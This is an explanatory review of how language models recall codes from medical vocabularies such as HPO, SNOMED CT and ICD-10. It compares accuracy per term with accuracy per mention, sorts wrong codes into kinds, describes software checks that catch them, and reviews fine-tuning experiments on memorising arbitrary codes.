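Given one random HPO term that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the regression assigns the first a higher probability of success 95% of the time (94% for Llama). It is less useful as a yes-or-no forecast. For GPT-4o, it was correct for 95% of terms, but forecasting failure for every term would have been correct for 91%, and it identified only 48% of the terms that GPT-4o got right. A low annotation count therefore predicts failure much more reliably than a high count predicts success.

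### Accuracy per term and per mention

Someone who has seen language models code ordinary clinical notes may find 8.8% hard to believe. The studies above count every term once, however rare it is. This is accuracy per term. A test built from real notes usually counts a term every time it occurs, which gives accuracy per mention. If aᵢ is the model's accuracy on term i, wᵢ is that term's share of all mentions, and the vocabulary has N terms, then

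accuracy per term = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

accuracy per mention = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_Na_N

Take an invented vocabulary of 1,000 terms. A model codes 100 common terms with 90% accuracy and 900 rare ones with 5% accuracy. The common terms make up 95% of the mentions in a set of notes. For simplicity, assume that accuracy is the same for every term within each group. Then

accuracy per term = (100 × 0.90 + 900 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 13.5%

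accuracy per mention = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 86%

Both figures are correct for the same model. A hospital that wants to know how many of the codes in its notes will be right needs the accuracy per mention, measured on notes like its own. A researcher who wants to know how much of the vocabulary the model has memorised needs the accuracy per term. A geneticist whose patient has one rare and telling feature needs the accuracy on rare terms, which is 5%, rather than either overall figure.

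Measuring accuracy per mention also makes progress on rare terms hard to see. If accuracy on the 900 rare terms rose from 5% to 50%, accuracy per term would rise from 13.5% to 54%. Accuracy per mention would rise only from 86% to 88%, which could be mistaken for chance variation on a small test set. If accuracy on the rare terms instead fell from 5% to zero, accuracy per mention would drop by only a quarter of a percentage point.

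In *Generative AI Accelerates Genotype–Phenotype Characterization of a 1600-Case Leigh Syndrome Virtual Cohort*, Shen (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn published descriptions of patients with Leigh syndrome, a severe inherited brain disorder, into HPO terms. The model produced 14,094 entries, each for one feature in one patient. It gave a valid HPO name or synonym in 10,716 of them, and the code was also right in 9,335 of these (87%). After people had corrected the rest, the dataset contained only 938 different terms, less than 5% of HPO. Many occurred repeatedly, such as global developmental delay (596 patients) and low muscle tone (502).

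The 87% excludes the 3,378 entries in which the model's wording matched no HPO name. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to 66%. Some codes may also have come from the web rather than memory, since Shen's instructions let the model use live web content for parts of the work. The gap between Gemini's 87% and GPT-4o's 8.8% therefore reflects at least a newer model, possible help from the web, and a count dominated by common features. Shen's data are not enough to separate these factors.

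Error rates also depend on whether repeated codes are counted each time or only once. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave models hospital discharge summaries with the mentions already marked and asked for the SNOMED CT code of each. Of all the codes that Claude Opus 4.6 returned, 13.6% did not exist in the current American edition, but the share was 34.5% when each distinct code was counted once. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 14.3% to 38.2%. The share rises because the models repeat non-existent codes less often, on average, than real ones.

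Hier and colleagues suspected in 2024 that common terms had inflated earlier results for HPO. Published error rates were between 40% and 60%, but GPT-4o's was 87% on their list of used terms. The earlier tests also differed in other ways, so the choice of terms can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. To address the problem, the group builds test sets with a fixed share of rare terms. *Balanced Benchmarking of Zero-Shot and RAG Approaches for Biomedical Term Normalization* (Do, Obafemi-Ajayi and Hier, 2025) does this with synthetic phrases, balanced by how common the term is in PubMed Central and how close the phrase is in meaning to the official term, so that neither common terms nor easy wording can dominate the score.

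Even a test balanced across term frequencies can leave out the hardest terms. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) sampled 800 HPO terms and 800 Gene Ontology terms, from common to rare, but excluded unused terms. By the estimate above, that exclusion alone would raise GPT-4o's HPO score from 8.8% to about 15%.

### Newer models

No study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 on the full list of HPO terms and reported accuracy by annotation count. Older results are mixed. On the Gene Ontology and ICD-10, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in almost every frequency bucket, so a better model can get more rare codes right as well as more common ones. On HPO, however, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all scored between 8% and 9.3%, although different companies trained them and GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4.

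The closest thing to a repeat is *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes* (Larsen, Campbell and colleagues, May 2026), in which five models found and coded the features in four synthetic genetics notes. In the condition where the models had no access to HPO, precision averaged 56%. The rate of mapping errors, in which a model found a real feature but gave it a wrong or non-existent code, averaged 40.9%, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 19.2%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared the highest F1, 0.62, and Qwen3 30B, a small model that hospitals can run on their own computers, had the lowest, 0.11.

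These accuracies are far higher than 8.8%, but they are measured per mention on a few notes. Each model processed each note at least 50 times, which measures consistency but adds no new terms to the test. The scoring was also more lenient, because the geneticist who checked the answers could accept a broader or narrower term, whereas Hier and colleagues required the exact code. Larsen and colleagues did not break their results down by how rare the terms are.

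In Born and colleagues' SNOMED CT test, GPT-5.2 gave the right code for 29.8% of the marked mentions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 45.3%. These scores may be somewhat too low, because many of the reference answers came from the researchers' own commercial coding software, and a model that chose a slightly broader or narrower concept was marked wrong. The study found almost no link between a concept's frequency and the share of non-existent codes, but this analysis did not cover codes that were valid but wrong.

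Song and colleagues tested the newest models, including gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, but gave them candidate HPO terms to choose from. They reported accuracy by the length of the phrase, its overlap with HPO's wording and the term's depth in the hierarchy, but not by annotation count. With gpt-5.6-sol, their system was right for 91.9% of one-word phrases and 73.2% of phrases with four or more words. In the 2024 test of GPT-4o, where the model only had to recall a term's number, length made no difference among the rarer terms.

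## Kinds of wrong code and the checks that catch them

A model that cannot recall the right code usually gives another one. Software can detect some of these wrong codes without knowing the right one. Others are valid, current codes, so detecting the error requires reading what the doctor wrote.

A *non-existent code* does not appear in any release of the vocabulary. For example, the SNOMED CT code for "Pregnancy time period" is 307159006. If a model writes 307159007 instead, the result cannot be a valid SNOMED CT code, because the last digit is a check digit calculated from the others.

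A *retired code* was once valid but has since been withdrawn. For example, the editors withdrew T-D0146, an old-style SNOMED code for "Spine", because it was ambiguous. DICOM (2024), the standard for medical images, now lists 421060004, "Structure of vertebral column", in its place. T-D0146 had replaced an older code.

Models also give codes from the wrong vocabulary. When Born and colleagues asked for the SNOMED CT code of MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, GPT-5.2 sometimes answered 787-2. This is the correct code in LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. The model also answered 33728-7, which is a LOINC code for the size of a tumour.

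A code can come from the right vocabulary but the wrong edition. Countries and companies add their own extensions to the international core of SNOMED CT. A code from the British extension is genuine, but an American hospital's software may not recognise it. ICD also has national versions. T36.0 is a complete code for penicillin poisoning in the World Health Organization's ICD-10, but ICD-10-CM requires three more characters.

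A *valid but wrong code* is real, current and from the right edition, but stands for a different concept from the one meant. It may be:

- too broad, such as "Adverse reaction" for an adverse reaction to a drug
- too narrow, such as "Oriented to person, time and place" for a confused patient who knew only one of the three
- a close neighbour, such as M25.561 (pain in the right knee) for a patient whose left knee hurts
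- unrelated, such as a diabetes code for a patient who does not have diabetes

The knee and diabetes examples come from *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025). In the diabetes example, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, the test doctors use to diagnose the disease.

Many papers call wrong codes "hallucinations", but they define the term differently, so their hallucination rates are often not comparable. Born and colleagues use the word only for codes missing from the required release. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also counts real codes that a model attached to the wrong name. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes Type I errors, which are ICD-10 codes that do not exist, from Type II errors, which are real codes for conditions the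 patient does not have. Software can eliminate Type I errors by looking up every code in the official list, but it can only reduce Type II errors.

### How often recent models give non-existent codes

The most detailed figures come from the SNOMED CT test of Born and colleagues. They used 272 discharge summaries that had been annotated with SNOMED CT codes for an earlier competition. The summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records. Born and colleagues set aside 204 as training material for a rival system and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other 68, which contain 24,087 annotated mentions.

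Each model did three versions of the task without access to SNOMED CT. In the easiest, the researchers marked the mentions and the model only supplied the codes, in batches of 50. The instructions required a code for every mention, with no option to decline. In the second version, the model also had to find the mentions, and in the hardest it had to give their exact character positions in the text as well. A code counted as non-existent if it was missing from the US Edition of 1 March 2025, which combines the international core with the American extension. A further version, with retrieval, produced almost no non-existent codes.

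| Model | Task | Non-existent, % of all codes | Non-existent, % of distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Mentions marked | 14.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Find mentions | 13.6 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Find mentions and positions | 12.2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentions marked | 13.6 | 34.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Find mentions | 10.9 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Find mentions and positions | 13.6 | 42.2 |
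| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions marked | 19.3 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Find mentions | 17.8 | 34.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Find mentions and positions | 18.8 | 55.0 |

(The text of the paper gives 52.5% as the highest share of distinct codes, but its own table contains the 55.0%.)

The second column is always higher because models repeat real codes more often than non-existent ones. Suppose a model gives the right code for hypertension 60 times, the right code for asthma 30 times, and ten different non-existent codes once each. Non-existent codes make up 10 of its 100 answers (10%) but 10 of its 12 distinct codes (83%).

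The real data are less extreme. If h is the non-existent share of all codes and d is the non-existent share of distinct codes, then

average uses of a real code / average uses of a non-existent code = ((1 − h) / h) × (d / (1 − d))

This ratio runs from 1.7 for GPT-5.2 to 5.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both in the hardest version of the task. A hospital that wants to know the chance that a code in its records does not exist needs the share of all codes. The share of distinct codes is more useful to someone cleaning a dataset who wants to know how much of its code list must be removed.

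All three models gave slightly more non-existent codes when the mentions were marked for them than when they had to find the mentions themselves. One likely reason is that a model that finds its own mentions can skip the difficult ones. Even Claude Opus 4.6 missed nearly half of the mentions. Short abbreviations for blood values, such as MCH and RDW, led to non-existent codes most often. SNOMED CT has codes for these, so a lack of real codes does not explain the errors.

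### Malformed codes and the "one-third" figure

The paper's tables show that nearly all of the non-existent codes break SNOMED CT's rules for how a code must be built, although its conclusion puts the share at roughly one-third. With the mentions marked, 38.2% of GPT-5.2's distinct codes did not exist and 36.9% were malformed, so malformed codes made up about 97% of the non-existent ones. Across the nine rows above, the share ranges from 96% to 99%. The one-third figure probably comes from the average share of malformed codes among *all* distinct codes, which is 36%. A simple format check would therefore catch almost every non-existent code, rather than a third of them.

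The same mistake seems to occur with retired codes in the conclusion, where they are given as about 4.5% of the erroneous codes. In the tables, they are 3.6% to 4.7% of all distinct codes. Most of them cannot have been counted as non-existent, because malformed codes account for almost all of that category. The share of codes that nobody should use is therefore a few percentage points higher than the table above shows.

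### A test set annotated by a competitor

All the authors work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing system for coding medical text. They re-annotated the test set with that system, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove the roughly 13% of annotations it classified as wrong. They kept the competition's original annotations only where the new ones did not overlap them. They acknowledge that this "clearly biases" accuracy comparisons in favour of their product.

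This bias can affect the accuracy figures but not the rates of non-existent codes, which depend only on the official release. For example, in one list of blood results, the annotation for "Creat" changed from "Creatinine measurement" to "Creatinine measurement, serum", so a model that gave the original answer would now be marked wrong.

The following breakdown for marked mentions should be read with that in mind.

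| Model | Matches the reference | Real code, no match | Non-existent | Matches among real codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% | 48.1% |

Even if software deleted every non-existent code, about half or more of the remaining codes would not match the reference. Many of these are probably near misses. A wrong but real code was about as likely to be more specific than the reference as less specific. Giving partial credit for concepts with similar names raised GPT-5.2's score on a stricter measure, which averages over concepts, from 6.7% to 38.8%. Some of that rise is automatic, because even unrelated medical names rarely get a similarity of zero.

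### Invented codes in other tests

Wrong answers were also mostly real codes in the memory test by Bombieri and colleagues. Codes that did not exist made up 7.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers on the Gene Ontology, 15.9% on Uberon and 30.2% on ICD-10. ICD-10 had the highest share for all four models, up to 53.6% for Pythia-12B. GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes often had labels that sounded similar to the correct ones, with a third of their words in common on average.

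The models also gave the same code for different concepts. The researchers asked GPT-4 about 42,854 Gene Ontology concepts, each with its own code, and it returned only 12,308 different codes. At least 30,546 of the answers (71%) must therefore have been wrong. Counting duplicates is an easy way to find errors when mapping a list of distinct concepts, because it doesn't require knowing the correct codes. It doesn't work for clinical notes, where two phrases may properly share a code.

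Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o 27 published photographs of patients with rare diseases and asked it, in Chinese, for the most obvious HPO terms and their identifiers. It named all the features that an expert panel expected in 13 of the 27 photographs. Of the 117 terms it produced, 67 (57.3%) had the wrong identifier, and 40 (34.2%) had a name that the researchers could not find in HPO. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 gave wrong identifiers more often, the smaller for 62 of its 63 terms and the larger for 46 of its 56.

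The counts of invented names and wrong identifiers cannot be added to give a total number of wrong terms, because a term can be in both. For both Llama models, the counts sum to more than the number of terms, so some terms must be in both. If all of GPT-4o's 40 invented names are also among its 67 wrong identifiers, then 27 of its 77 real names (35%) had the wrong identifier. If none are, then 67 of the 77 did (87%). The published totals do not settle which figure is closer, but an invented name can hardly have a right identifier, which suggests the lower one.

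The same study found that GPT-4o's suggestions still helped junior doctors. Ten doctors who saw the suggestions and could search HPO described 67.4% of the images correctly, compared with 20.4% for ten doctors who could only search. But when GPT-4o overlooked the extra fingers or toes in a photograph of Bardet-Biedl syndrome, an inherited disorder, only four of the ten doctors who saw its suggestions got that image right, compared with six of the ten who did not.

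Zhong and colleagues argue that a wrong identifier does limited damage if the name is right, because diagnostic software can work from the name. This is true only if the software receives the name along with the identifier and gives the name priority. A program that receives only HP:0001250 will treat the patient as having seizures, even if the model wrote a different name beside it.

### Format and check digit

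The checks below go from the simplest to the most demanding.

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Format and check digit | Most non-existent SNOMED CT codes; codes with another vocabulary's format | Nearly all non-existent HPO codes; retired codes; codes from other extensions; valid but wrong codes |
| Presence in the current release | All non-existent codes | Retired codes that are still in the file; valid but wrong codes |
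| Active status | Retired codes | Valid but wrong codes |
| Edition | Codes from extensions that the user does not have | Valid but wrong codes |
| Official label against intended term | A right name with a wrong code; many unrelated codes | A wrong concept with a matching name and code |
| Repeated questions | Some guesses | Errors that the model makes consistently |

A format check is almost useless for HPO, whose identifiers have no check digit. Hier and colleagues even included the pattern in their 2025 prompt for the models to follow. ICD-10-CM has no check digit either, so a format check can spot a missing character but can't detect M25.561 written in place of M25.562, because both are well formed.

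SNOMED CT allows a stricter check, because its numbers have a structure, which SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* describes. The last digit is a check digit. The two digits before it show whether the number stands for a concept or for something else, such as a description, and whether it comes from the international core or an extension. In extension codes, the seven digits before those identify the organisation that issued the code. One of the samples in SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* is 10989121108, which breaks down as follows:

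- 1: the item's own number
- 0989121: the organisation
- 10: a concept from an extension
- 8: the check digit

These rules can catch a code from another vocabulary even when it is all digits. OMIM's number for Marfan syndrome, 154700, is long enough to be a SNOMED CT code, but it has 70 where a concept must have 00 or 10.

SNOMED International's *Check-Digit Computation* sets out how to test the check digit, using a method named after the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff. Software works through the number from right to left and keeps a running value that starts at zero. At each position it swaps the digit for another from a fixed table, then uses the result to find the next running value in a second table. The code passes if the final value is zero. For 100005, the lowest number a concept can have, the running values are 5, 9, 4, 7, 3 and 0.

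SNOMED International added the check digit to catch typing and copying errors, according to its *Check-digit*. The check detects every change of a single digit, as Atractor's *Type of errors detected by Verhoeff scheme* notes, so if a model outputs a real code with one digit wrong, that code always fails. A wholly invented code with a random final digit passes one time in ten, because exactly one of the ten possible final digits is valid for any given earlier digits.

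By that reasoning, about a tenth of the invented codes in Born and colleagues' test should have passed the check-digit test, but only 1% to 4% of the non-existent codes were well formed. This is probably because many of the invented codes that passed happened to belong to another concept and so counted as real. If so, the check digit is less reassuring than it seems, because it removes invented codes that a lookup would have caught anyway and leaves those that belong to other concepts.

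### Presence, active status and edition

Looking up a code in the vocabulary's current release catches every non-existent code, however plausible it looks. The release must be the right one, because checking against a list of ICD-10-CM codes from before October 2026 would reject new codes such as C78.31 and accept codes that the October update deleted.

A SNOMED CT code can be in the release files but no longer in use, because SNOMED International never deletes or reuses a code. According to the Health and Social Care Information Centre's *SNOMED CT Inactives Fact sheet v1.0* (2019), written for the English health service, retired concepts stay in the files with a 0 in the "active" field and lose their parents and children in the hierarchy. Software that checks only whether a code is in the file will accept them. HPO's download also includes thousands of retired terms. HL7's exchange standards,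 which many hospital systems use to share data, have an "inactive" property for marking retired codes.

Software can replace some retired codes automatically. SNOMED International's *Changes to components* specifies that a concept retired as a duplicate should have a link to the concept with the same meaning. But a concept whose meaning the editors could not establish has no such link, and SNOMED International's *Outdated Concept* notes that some outdated concepts have no suitable replacement. If the model chose the wrong concept, automatic replacement will produce a current code for that wrong concept.

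An edition check looks for codes that the hospital's edition does not contain. When the mentions were marked, GPT-5.2 gave codes from eight SNOMED CT extensions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from five and Claude Opus 4.6 from two. The two that Claude Opus 4.6 used belong to the British National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. Across all their tests, Born and colleagues also found about a dozen organisation numbers that do not belong to anyone.

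Rejecting every code that has a foreign organisation number would throw out good codes. When one organisation hands a concept over to another, the concept keeps its number, according to SNOMED International's *Inactivation Values (with Comments)*. The number shows who issued a code, not which editions contain it today. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial coding service, returned codes from 14 extensions in the same study, yet the study lists none of its codes as missing from the US Edition. If both figures are right, all those codes were usable in an American hospital. So the extension counts for the language models don't show how many of their codes were unusable.

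It is safer to look up each code in the exact edition the hospital uses. This lookup checks both that the code exists and that it belongs to the right edition. A separate edition check is necessary only when the software holds several editions at once.

### Comparing the label with the intended term

After these checks, every remaining code is real, current and from the right edition. The next step is to check what each code stands for. If the model gives both a name and a code, software can look up the code's official label and compare it with the name. The answer "Ataxia, HP:0001250" fails because the official label of HP:0001250 is "Seizure". Yuan and colleagues describe the knee error as a mismatch of this kind, in which the model gave the correct description, for the left knee, but the code for the right knee. The comparison has to accept official synonyms, or it will reject many correct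 codes.

This check catches codes that the model has recalled incorrectly, but not misunderstandings of the patient's condition. If a model wrongly identifies a patient as having diabetes and writes "Type 2 diabetes" with the matching code, the error passes the check because the name and code agree.

Software can instead compare a code's official label with the words in the note, but similar words can mislead. In the original annotations of the discharge summaries, "infiltrates" on a chest X-ray, which are abnormal areas in the lung, had the code for "Infiltration", a procedure. The new annotation is "Radiologic infiltrate of lung".

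Valid codes that don't match the patient's record are the hardest errors to catch, because checking them against the vocabulary finds nothing wrong. An automated check or a human reviewer has to interpret the record to find the mistake, and that is the same task that went wrong during coding.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick the right code for a note from a list of that code and its neighbours in the classification. They used outpatient notes to which two experts had independently assigned ICD-10-CM codes. When the neighbours were siblings, meaning codes under the same parent, the model chose correctly 88.3% of the time if the list showed only descriptions and 82.5% if it showed only codes. When the list mixed several kinds of neighbours, it chose correctly 82.2% of the time from descriptions.

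The check helped weak coders more than strong ones. It raised F1 from 41.6 to 47.2 when Claude 3 Haiku had assigned the original codes, but F1 went from 55.6 to 55.5 when the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had assigned them with a more detailed prompt. A perfect checker with the same lists of neighbours would have reached 66.4, so the lists often contained a correct code that the checker did not choose.

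Near misses also account for less of the problem than the paper suggests. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 43.0 when only exact codes counted, and 53.8 when the researchers also accepted codes that matched up to two levels higher in the hierarchy. That closes about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. The remaining errors were further off, or were codes that the model missed or should not have given at all.

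### Asking the same question again

Someone who doubts an answer may ask the model again. Bombieri and colleagues tested whether a stable answer is more likely to be right. They took 1,000 concepts each from the Gene Ontology and ICD-10, 20 from each of their 50 frequency buckets, and asked for each code in three ways: ten times in identical words with the randomness of the output set to zero, at 11 levels of randomness, and in five languages. If they asked M times and received U different answers, the stability score was

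1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

Eleven questions with three different answers, for example, score 0.8. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1.

Repeating the identical question did not help separate right codes from wrong ones. With the randomness set to zero, the model picks the most probable token at each step, so it usually repeats a wrong guess as consistently as a right answer. Changing the randomness or the language was more informative. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation between a bucket's average stability and its accuracy was 0.95 on the Gene Ontology and 0.87 on ICD-10 when the randomness varied, and 0.85 and 0.77 when the language varied. The lowest correlation for any model was 0.54, for Gemini 1.5 Flash on ICD-10 across languages. This fits with how models write codes. If training has made one digit far more probable than the rest, a little randomness rarely changes it, but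 it is more likely to change a guess, where several digits have similar probabilities.

An unstable answer is therefore a good reason to look the code up, but a stable answer is weaker evidence that the code is right. The correlations compare averages over 20 concepts and do not show how many wrong codes would remain if a hospital accepted only stable answers. The researchers ran the full test on GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia-12B, all much older than the models hospitals can use now, and left out GPT-4 to save money. They also supplied each concept's official name, so they tested only whether the models could recall its code. A model that misreads a haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c may return the same wrong diabetes code every time.

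## Why models fail to remember rare codes

Researchers who study these failures mostly attribute them to training data in which the code seldom or never appears next to its term.

1. An arbitrary code has no connection with the meaning of its term, so a model cannot work it out.
2. A model can therefore recall the code only if the two appeared together in its training text.
3. Annotation counts and literature counts roughly track how often they did.
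4. For unused terms, this hardly ever happened.

If the premises are true, accuracy should fall as terms become rarer and be close to zero for unused ones, which is what the memory tests found. But rare terms differ from common ones in other ways too. For example, they tend to have longer names, and many are probably newer. To find out whether exposure itself makes the difference, researchers need to show a model some codes many more times and leave its exposure to other codes unchanged.

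### Training a model on 600 codes

Pericharla and colleagues ran such an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They used HPO, the Gene Ontology and gene names from the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC). HGNC gives every gene both a symbol and a number. For example, tumor protein p53 has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. The researchers could therefore compare a meaningful code with an arbitrary one for the same gene.

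For each vocabulary, the researchers ranked the codes by how often they occur in PubMed Central and drew 30 pairs of term and code from each of 20 equal bins, giving 600 training pairs. They withheld another 600 pairs of similar frequency and left out terms that no annotation uses. Each training pair appeared in five differently worded questions, and the model went through the set 20 times (20 "epochs"), so it was trained on each pair 100 times. The training method, LoRA, adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each task.

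In the table, "gained" means that the model was wrong before training and right afterwards, and "lost" means the reverse. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Right before training | Gained, trained pairs | Gained, withheld pairs | Lost, withheld pairs | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 0.5 | 20.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 1.0 | 42.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 33.3 |
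| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5 | 19.5 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 98.7 |
| HPO code to term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gene Ontology code to term | 0.2 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 17.0 |
| HGNC number to gene name | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Symbol to gene name | 45.8 | 50.5 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 89.8 |

The model learned 124 of the 600 HPO codes it practised and gained one of the 600 withheld codes. In the Gene Ontology, it learned 257 of the practised codes, and gained seven and lost eight of the withheld ones. The practised and withheld codes were equally common beforehand, so the extra exposure must have caused the difference. Learning hundreds of arbitrary codes did not help the model with any others, as the first two premises imply.

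The paper reports that the trained model outscored GPT-4o on HPO, 21.2% to 8.8%. A note in the paper says the scores cover both the training pairs and the withheld pairs, but the 21.2% matches the model's score on the pairs it was trained on alone. It got about 0.4% of the withheld HPO pairs right.

The few gains on withheld codes probably come from those the model could already produce occasionally. For *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi first asked the same model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its output, and counted a pair as latent knowledge if the model gave the right code at least once. They then trained the model on 400 Gene Ontology pairs and tested it after every epoch on 379 withheld pairs that it had got wrong at the start. It gave the right code for 22 of these (5.8%) at some point. Most of the 22 were among the 40 or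 so pairs with latent knowledge, and almost none were among the other 338.

The same training also made the model forget codes. Of the 43 Gene Ontology codes it got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. It was much less likely to forget codes included in the training than codes the researchers had withheld.

### Arbitrary and meaningful codes

Gene symbols were the only codes for which the model improved much on withheld pairs. When given the gene name and asked for the symbol, it gained 8.2% and lost 4.3%, a net rise of about four percentage points. When given the symbol and asked for the name, the net rise was 21 points. A model can partly work out these pairs because a symbol usually abbreviates the gene's name. The model may also have improved partly by learning the style of HGNC's official names from 600 examples, since its answers had to match those names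 exactly.

Pericharla and colleagues looked for the difference between symbols and numbers in the model's embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (4,096 in this case) that represents a piece of text inside the model. Texts that the model treats as similar tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

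It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each term, the researchers calculated

Δ = cos(term, its own code) − average cos(term, all the other codes)

If Δ is close to zero, a term's embedding is no closer to its own code than to other codes. Δ was close to zero for HPO codes, Gene Ontology codes and HGNC numbers, and clearly above zero only for gene symbols. In an October 2025 version of the study, Pericharla and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.54 between gene names and their own symbols, compared with 0.48 for other symbols.

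That gap is small, and the researchers call the differences modest. Part of it may come from shared letters rather than shared meaning. A Δ of zero also doesn't show that a model hasn't learned a code, since GPT-4 gave many Gene Ontology codes correctly by memorising them. The comparison shows only that the embeddings of arbitrary codes offer the model no visible shortcut.

The two kinds of gene code also differ in how often they appear in print. The symbols in the sample averaged 9,309 hits in PubMed Central, while the HGNC numbers averaged one. The gap between GPT-4o's scores, 98.7% on symbols and 8.5% on numbers, therefore can't be attributed to meaning alone. A cleaner test would use meaningful codes that are rare in print, or arbitrary ones that are common.

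### From code back to term

Models are worse at naming the term for a code than at giving the code for a term. Untrained GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of the HPO terms but the right term for none of the codes. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that word order in medical writing explains this. Authors write "ataxia (HP:0001251)", with the term first, so a model gets little practice in predicting the term from the code. Other researchers have found the same asymmetry with ordinary facts. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B, which they call the "reversal curse".

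However, word order in the original training text can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model to go from HPO code to term, showing it each pair 100 times in that direction, and it still learned none of the 600. This direction may be harder because HPO codes all look much alike, so the model has to tell them apart by a few digits and then write the official name without a mistake.

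Asking a model what its own code means is therefore a poor check, because the model's recall is weakest when it goes from a code to its meaning.

### Why equal practice did not give equal results

Every HPO pair appeared 100 times in the training set, but the pairs that the model learned were already more common outside it. They averaged 46.9 annotations and 2.5 PubMed Central hits, compared with 7.0 and 0.6 for the 473 pairs that the model still got wrong. The Gene Ontology results showed the same pattern.

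The total number of exposures does not seem to be all that matters, because a difference of two printed hits still had an effect after 100 new exposures. Earlier exposure may leave weak associations that later training can build on. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, the model learned HPO codes for which it had latent knowledge in an average of 2.9 epochs, compared with 11.4 for the others.

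A model may also remember part of a code. Llama 3.1 splits the seven digits of an HPO code into groups of three, three and one, so the code for ataxia becomes 000, 125 and 1. If the model answers HP:0001259, two of the three groups are right. In *Prior Knowledge Shapes Success When Large Language Models Are Fine-Tuned*, Hier, Platt and Nguyen (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on all 18,988 HPO terms for three epochs. Its accuracy on 799 terms that occur in neurology notes rose from 4.0% to 14.8%. Accuracy improved on terms where the model had one or two groups right before training, but not on terms where it had none.

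Rare codes are slower to learn, then, but they are not impossible to learn. The latent-knowledge study used the same small model and nearly the same settings as Pericharla and colleagues, yet the model learned 71.9% of 800 HPO codes within 20 epochs. Even among codes without latent knowledge, it learned 69.7%. (Some of these probably did have weak associations. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a code each time, 50 attempts will miss it about 36% of the time.)

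Neither paper explains why one run ended near 21% and the other near 72%. The latent-knowledge study counted a code as learned from the first correct answer, even if the model later got it wrong, which must account for some of the gap. The amount of training also differed. Over 20 epochs, a model's weights are updated about 625 times with 200 pairs, 1,875 times with 600 and 2,500 times with 800. HPO gains rose in the same order. In the October 2025 version, with 200 pairs, Pericharla and colleagues found a gain of only 2.5 points on trained HPO terms.

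The Gene Ontology results do not fit this pattern, because the gain was 77.0 points with 200 pairs and 42.8 with 600. The 200 pairs came only from the cellular-component branch, while the 600 came from all three branches, so the codes may not have been equally difficult. Hier, Platt and Nguyen also describe another group's experiment, in which an older Llama model recalled its trained HPO codes almost perfectly after 99 epochs. The gain of 20.7 points is therefore the result of one training recipe, not an upper limit on what a model can memorise.

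### Whether the counts measure exposure

Bombieri and colleagues counted the web pages that contain both a term and its code. This measure comes closest to how often a model saw the two together in training. The average Gene Ontology pair was about 50 times as common on the web as on PubMed, which is part of Pythia's training data, but the two counts ranked the concepts similarly, with a correlation of 0.80.

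The results also suggest that the models learned many codes from web pages that mention them, rather than mainly from copies of the Gene Ontology's own file. That file lists every concept with its code, whether or not anyone uses it, so models that learned mainly from it would have recalled rare and common codes about equally well. Instead, accuracy rises steeply with web frequency.

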